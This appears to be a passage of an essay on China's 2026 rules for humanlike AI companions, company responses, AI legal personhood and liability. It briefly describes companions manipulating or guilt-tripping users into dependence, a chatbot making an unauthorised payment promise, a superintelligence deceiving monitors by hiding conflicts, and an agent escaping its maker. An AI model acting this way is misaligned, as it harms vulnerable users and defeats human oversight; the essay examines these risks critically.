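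Companies may not aim for their service to replace social contact, control users' minds or cause addiction. They may not flatter users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or manipulate users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. When a user wants to leave, the service must end the conversation promptly.

If a user's mood swings to an extreme, a companion AI system must offer calming words and encourage the person to seek help. If the user clearly shows suicidal intent or is suffering a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact.

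Nobody under 18 may have a virtual partner or virtual relative. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other service of this kind. Providers must try to identify minors and switch them to a special mode in which guardians can receive warnings, block characters and limit spending. Their duties to older people are milder. They must offer guidance on healthy use, display prominent warnings and promptly answer requests for help.

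Users can copy and delete their conversations. Providers generally may not share them without the user's clear consent, and they need separate consent to train models on any sensitive personal information in them.

The December draft differed on several of these points:

| Matter | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives under 18 |
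| Stated intention to commit suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes, but a human need not take over |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives or particular acquaintances | No such ban |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent needed for all of them | Separate consent needed for sensitive personal information |
| Two hours of continuous use | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time |
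| Fines | None of its own | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

Protection for minors became stricter, while companies gained more freedom with adults. Dropping the human takeover requirement is the most worrying change. A trained person might notice that a joke about death is serious, while a program that misses this may also fail to call for help. Human takeover would have meant having staff available around the clock, which smaller companies might have struggled to afford, but regulators could have limited the requirement to large services.

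The maximum fine, about US$30,000, applies when a violation endangers people's life or health and causes harm. That is a small sum for a company the size of ByteDance, and the power to suspend a service matters more. Providers also need a safety assessment before launching a humanlike service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

### How ByteDance and Alibaba responded

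The rules still allow adults to have AI companions, but the companies behind the largest chatbots withdrew theirs. Tencent removed the companion service from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance told Doubao's users a few days later that its custom agents would go offline on 15 July because of "product function adjustments". Alibaba said it would disable Qwen's humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July and its wider agent service on 15 July.

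Users could name these agents and give each a fixed character, such as a tutor or a companion. The most popular included virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed digital therapists and imitations of pop idols, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*.

The companies apparently found it safer to remove the feature than to guess how regulators would apply the rules. Lv (2026), in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*, reports that the authorities had not yet published detailed standards. Some users argued that the companies could have checked ages or charged for access instead. Liu Dingding, an internet commentator, told Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, that the companies might also be cutting spending on a business with limited commercial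 prospects.

ByteDance gave Doubao's users three months to move their agents to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. Sixth Tone found that other chatbot apps also gained users and began asking for identification. So the rules seem to have moved many companions from general chatbots to specialised apps, where checking age is easier. Users may not become less dependent as a result, since a person who downloads an app only for companionship may use it more.

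### Five hours a day with a companion

Suppose Mrs Zhou, a 68-year-old widow who lives alone, talks for five hours each evening to an AI companion with her late husband's voice and manner. The draft rules would have banned this service because it imitates a relative, but the final rules allow it.

When she registers, the provider must ask for her age and an emergency contact, and she names her daughter. The provider must tell her that she is talking to AI, and remind her of the time after two hours and again after four. If it notices she is becoming dependent, it must also show pop-up reminders that the words come from a machine.

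None of this requires her to stop. She already knows that her husband is dead and that a machine is answering her, so the notices may have little effect on her.

The limits on the companion's behaviour could help her more. If it begged her to stay whenever she said goodnight, it would interfere with her right to leave. If it told her that her daughter had never understood her, it could encourage dependence and damage a real relationship. Making her feel guilty until she bought it an anniversary gift could count as manipulation.

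If she says that she wants to join her husband, the provider must treat this as a possible suicide threat. It must offer help and, once her intention is clear, call her daughter. It must also intervene if a fraudster is taking her savings. But the provider can detect either danger only by monitoring some of her most private conversations. The Measures require it to protect her privacy, but do not specify how much it may read.

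If Mrs Zhou were 45 and severely depressed, she would lose the special protection for older users, although she might be in greater danger. Dong and Wang criticise the rules for relying on a single criterion to identify vulnerable people and propose taking mental condition into account.

These duties all protect Mrs Zhou, and the companion has no protection of its own. She can delete its entire history without giving a reason. The company can close the service, usually after giving notice, and nobody has to consider whether the companion would prefer to continue. Under Zeng's charter, which calls for laws suited to several kinds of intelligent life, that question would arise only for a future AI that was alive.

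Even Mrs Zhou has little right to keep her companion. Some users objected to Doubao's shutdown because they had long relationships with their agents, but the Measures only required notice. Regulators treat attachment mainly as a danger of using the service, although it also makes losing the service painful. A right to move a companion's memory and settings to another app would respect that attachment without giving the companion any rights. Users' existing right to copy their conversations is a useful start, but another provider might be unable to recreate the character from them.

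### A contract with a robot

The Fudan philosopher Yang Qingfeng goes further than the law and wants a contract between humans and superintelligence. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose "ethical contracts" between humans and robots for a future society that includes artificial superintelligence (ASI). They want to move from one-way alignment to "co-contracting", in which both sides take part.

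Yang and colleagues call a contract negative when it rests on necessity alone, like the alliances states have often formed because of scarcity or danger. A state that becomes strong enough may leave such an alliance. The group wants a positive contract, one with some further basis. But calling the contract positive does not give the stronger party a reason to stay, so Zhao Tingyang's doubt remains.

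The group also wants to go beyond the "smart contracts" used with blockchains, the shared digital ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. A smart contract is a program that carries out agreed terms automatically, for example by releasing a payment when goods arrive. Ethical terms often conflict, so carrying them out automatically could do harm. Under the proposed mechanism, a system would check for conflicts in real time, put any it finds on hold and refer them to people for a final decision.

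Suspending a conflict requires a way to record that a question is still open. Yang and colleagues use a four-valued logic for this. In ordinary logic, a statement is either true or false. The best-known four-valued logic, which the philosopher Nuel Belnap developed in the 1970s, adds "both" and "neither". Suppose Mrs Zhou has a care robot, and the statement is "The robot may phone her daughter". Its value depends on the contract and the situation:

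- *True*: she has fallen, and the contract allows calls after a fall.
- *False*: she is well and has told the robot not to call.
- *Both*: she has stopped taking her medicine, so the clause on health allows a call, but the clause on privacy forbids it.
- *Neither*: her daughter has moved abroad, and the contract has no clause on international calls.

In ordinary logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a robot that accepted both clauses about the medicine could derive permission to do anything. Belnap's logic prevents the contradiction from affecting unrelated clauses, so the robot could suspend the decision about the phone call and continue to follow the rest of the contract. People would then decide whether health or privacy should come first.

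Waiting for them may harm Mrs Zhou, who could become seriously ill before they answer. The contract would need a default for urgent cases, such as the Interim Measures' instruction to call an emergency contact. Human deliberation would also require more than 1,000 full-time reviewers if a million robots each raised one conflict a month and each conflict took ten minutes to settle. With too few reviewers, each would approve suggestions without much thought, and humans would have little real authority.

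Yang and colleagues call the system that puts this into practice "Ethicist AI". The contract is at its core, and they argue that engineers can represent both the contract and the system formally. Such a system could help an honest robot that was unsure what to do. But a superintelligence that wanted to deceive people could fail to report a conflict, so someone would need a separate way to check the monitoring.

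The proposal is clearer than super co-alignment about who makes the final decision, because people settle the suspended conflicts. AI would help make the contract but would not be an equal party to it. A robot also could not sign a legally binding contract in China today.

### What Chinese law says about AI as a person

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, recognises three kinds of participant in civil law: natural persons, legal persons and organisations without legal personality, such as partnerships. A natural person is a human being, who has the capacity for rights from birth until death (Article 13). A legal person is an organisation, such as a company, that can hold rights and duties independently (Article 57). AI belongs to none of these categories. Article 58 requires a legal person to have its own name, organisation, domicile and property or funds, which a chatbot lacks.

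Chinese courts have applied the same view. In November 2023, in *Li v. Liu*, the Beijing Internet Court gave copyright protection to a picture a man had made with an image generator. It held that the AI model could not be the author, because only people and legally recognised organisations can be authors. It found that the man was the author because he had chosen the prompts and settings and adjusted the result.

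In a later case, a man asked a chatbot about a university and got incorrect information. The chatbot then told him that it would pay 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong, and he sued the company that ran it. In a decision that Chinese media reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that AI is not a subject of civil law and cannot make a binding declaration of its own. The promise did not bind the company either, because the company had not authorised the chatbot to make it.

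The court also treated the chatbot's answers as a service instead of a product, so the man had to prove that the company was at fault. He lost. The chatbot's lack of legal standing did not make the company automatically liable for its answers. Under Article 1202, however, the producer of a defective physical product is liable for the damage it causes even without fault. An owner injured by a defective care robot might have an easier case than someone who followed a chatbot's bad advice.

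The Interim Measures leave AI without legal personality. They place duties on providers however lifelike a companion seems.

### When several agents cause one harm

Yang and colleagues cite Zhang Ping of Peking University, who considers the legal liability of "silicon-based entities" a pressing problem. Zhang expects responsibility to be particularly difficult to divide when several agents cause harm together.

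Suppose one company's agent books a delivery, another's chooses the route and a third's controls the vehicle. Each follows reasonable instructions, but together they send the vehicle along a pavement, where it injures a child. The child's parents would have to use the companies' own records to find out which one made the decisive mistake, and possibly none of them was at fault by itself.

Supporters of limited standing for AI can argue that the parents should have a single party to sue. The law could register each agent, or the group of agents, and require it to have its own fund or insurance. An agent would not need to be conscious for this, and would gain no right to vote, refuse work or stay switched on. Courts in England have long let people bring claims against a ship, although nobody thinks ships have feelings. Companies, too, are legal persons because people find this useful.

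The main objection is that makers could use the agent to avoid liability. Suppose the agent's fund contains one million yuan and the child's injuries cost five million. If only the agent is liable, the family goes without the other four million. The maker also has less reason to prevent the accident. Suppose a safety improvement would cost 500,000 yuan and remove a 20 per cent chance of the injury. The improvement is worth making because it prevents an expected one million yuan in harm. But a maker that could lose only the money in the fund would avoid an expected loss of just 200,000 yuan, so it would be cheaper for the maker to leave the fault in place.

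A law could answer this objection by making the agent's fund pay first and the companies pay the rest. Each company would owe a share unless it proved that its agent had not contributed. But most of the benefit would come from the insurance and the companies' liability, which do not require the agent to be a legal person. Compulsory insurance already pays the victims of car accidents, although a car has no legal standing. I think limited standing adds too little to justify the risk, at least while every agent has an identifiable company behind it.

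An agent might one day operate without such a company, for example if its maker went bankrupt after copies had spread to computers abroad. Giving the agent legal standing would help its victims only if it had money that a court could seize. An agent that could hide itself could probably hide its money too, so preventing its escape would protect victims better than allowing them to sue it.

### Identity cards for humanoid robots

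A humanoid robot's identity number would work more like a car's number plate than a person's identity card. It would let people trace the robot and its owner without giving the robot any rights, whereas a person's card confirms the identity of someone who already has rights. The 2026 debate over identity cards for these robots can therefore give the false impression that they are becoming citizens.

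If a robot broke Mrs Zhou's arm, investigators could use such a number to find its maker, its owner, its repair history and perhaps the version of the software it was running. These records would help to show whether the fault lay in the design, a repair or the way somebody used the robot. For agents that exist only as software, the common identification methods in China's July 2026 initiative could serve a similar purpose. Each running copy of an agent would need its own number, in addition to one for the model, because two copies can have different instructions and permissions.

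Tracing robots can also reduce their owners' privacy. A household robot can record its owner's movements and conversations, and a number that linked these records to a central register could reveal much more about the owner than about the robot. The register could instead hold the technical history and leave the recordings with the owner, and investigators would have to give the owner a reason before seeing them.

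Chinese regulation of robots has so far concentrated on safety and responsibility. The industry ministry's 2026 standards for humanoid robots address physical safety and responsibility, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun. The internet regulator has also published draft rules on digital virtual humans. The Straits Times reported in July that two robotics industry groups had asked for stronger ethical safeguards as companion robots began to enter homes.

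Physical robots will make the questions in the Interim Measures harder. A chatbot that must stop when Mrs Zhou says goodbye can end the conversation, but a robot helping her down the stairs cannot safely stop at once. Its makers will have to decide in advance when it should finish the task before obeying.
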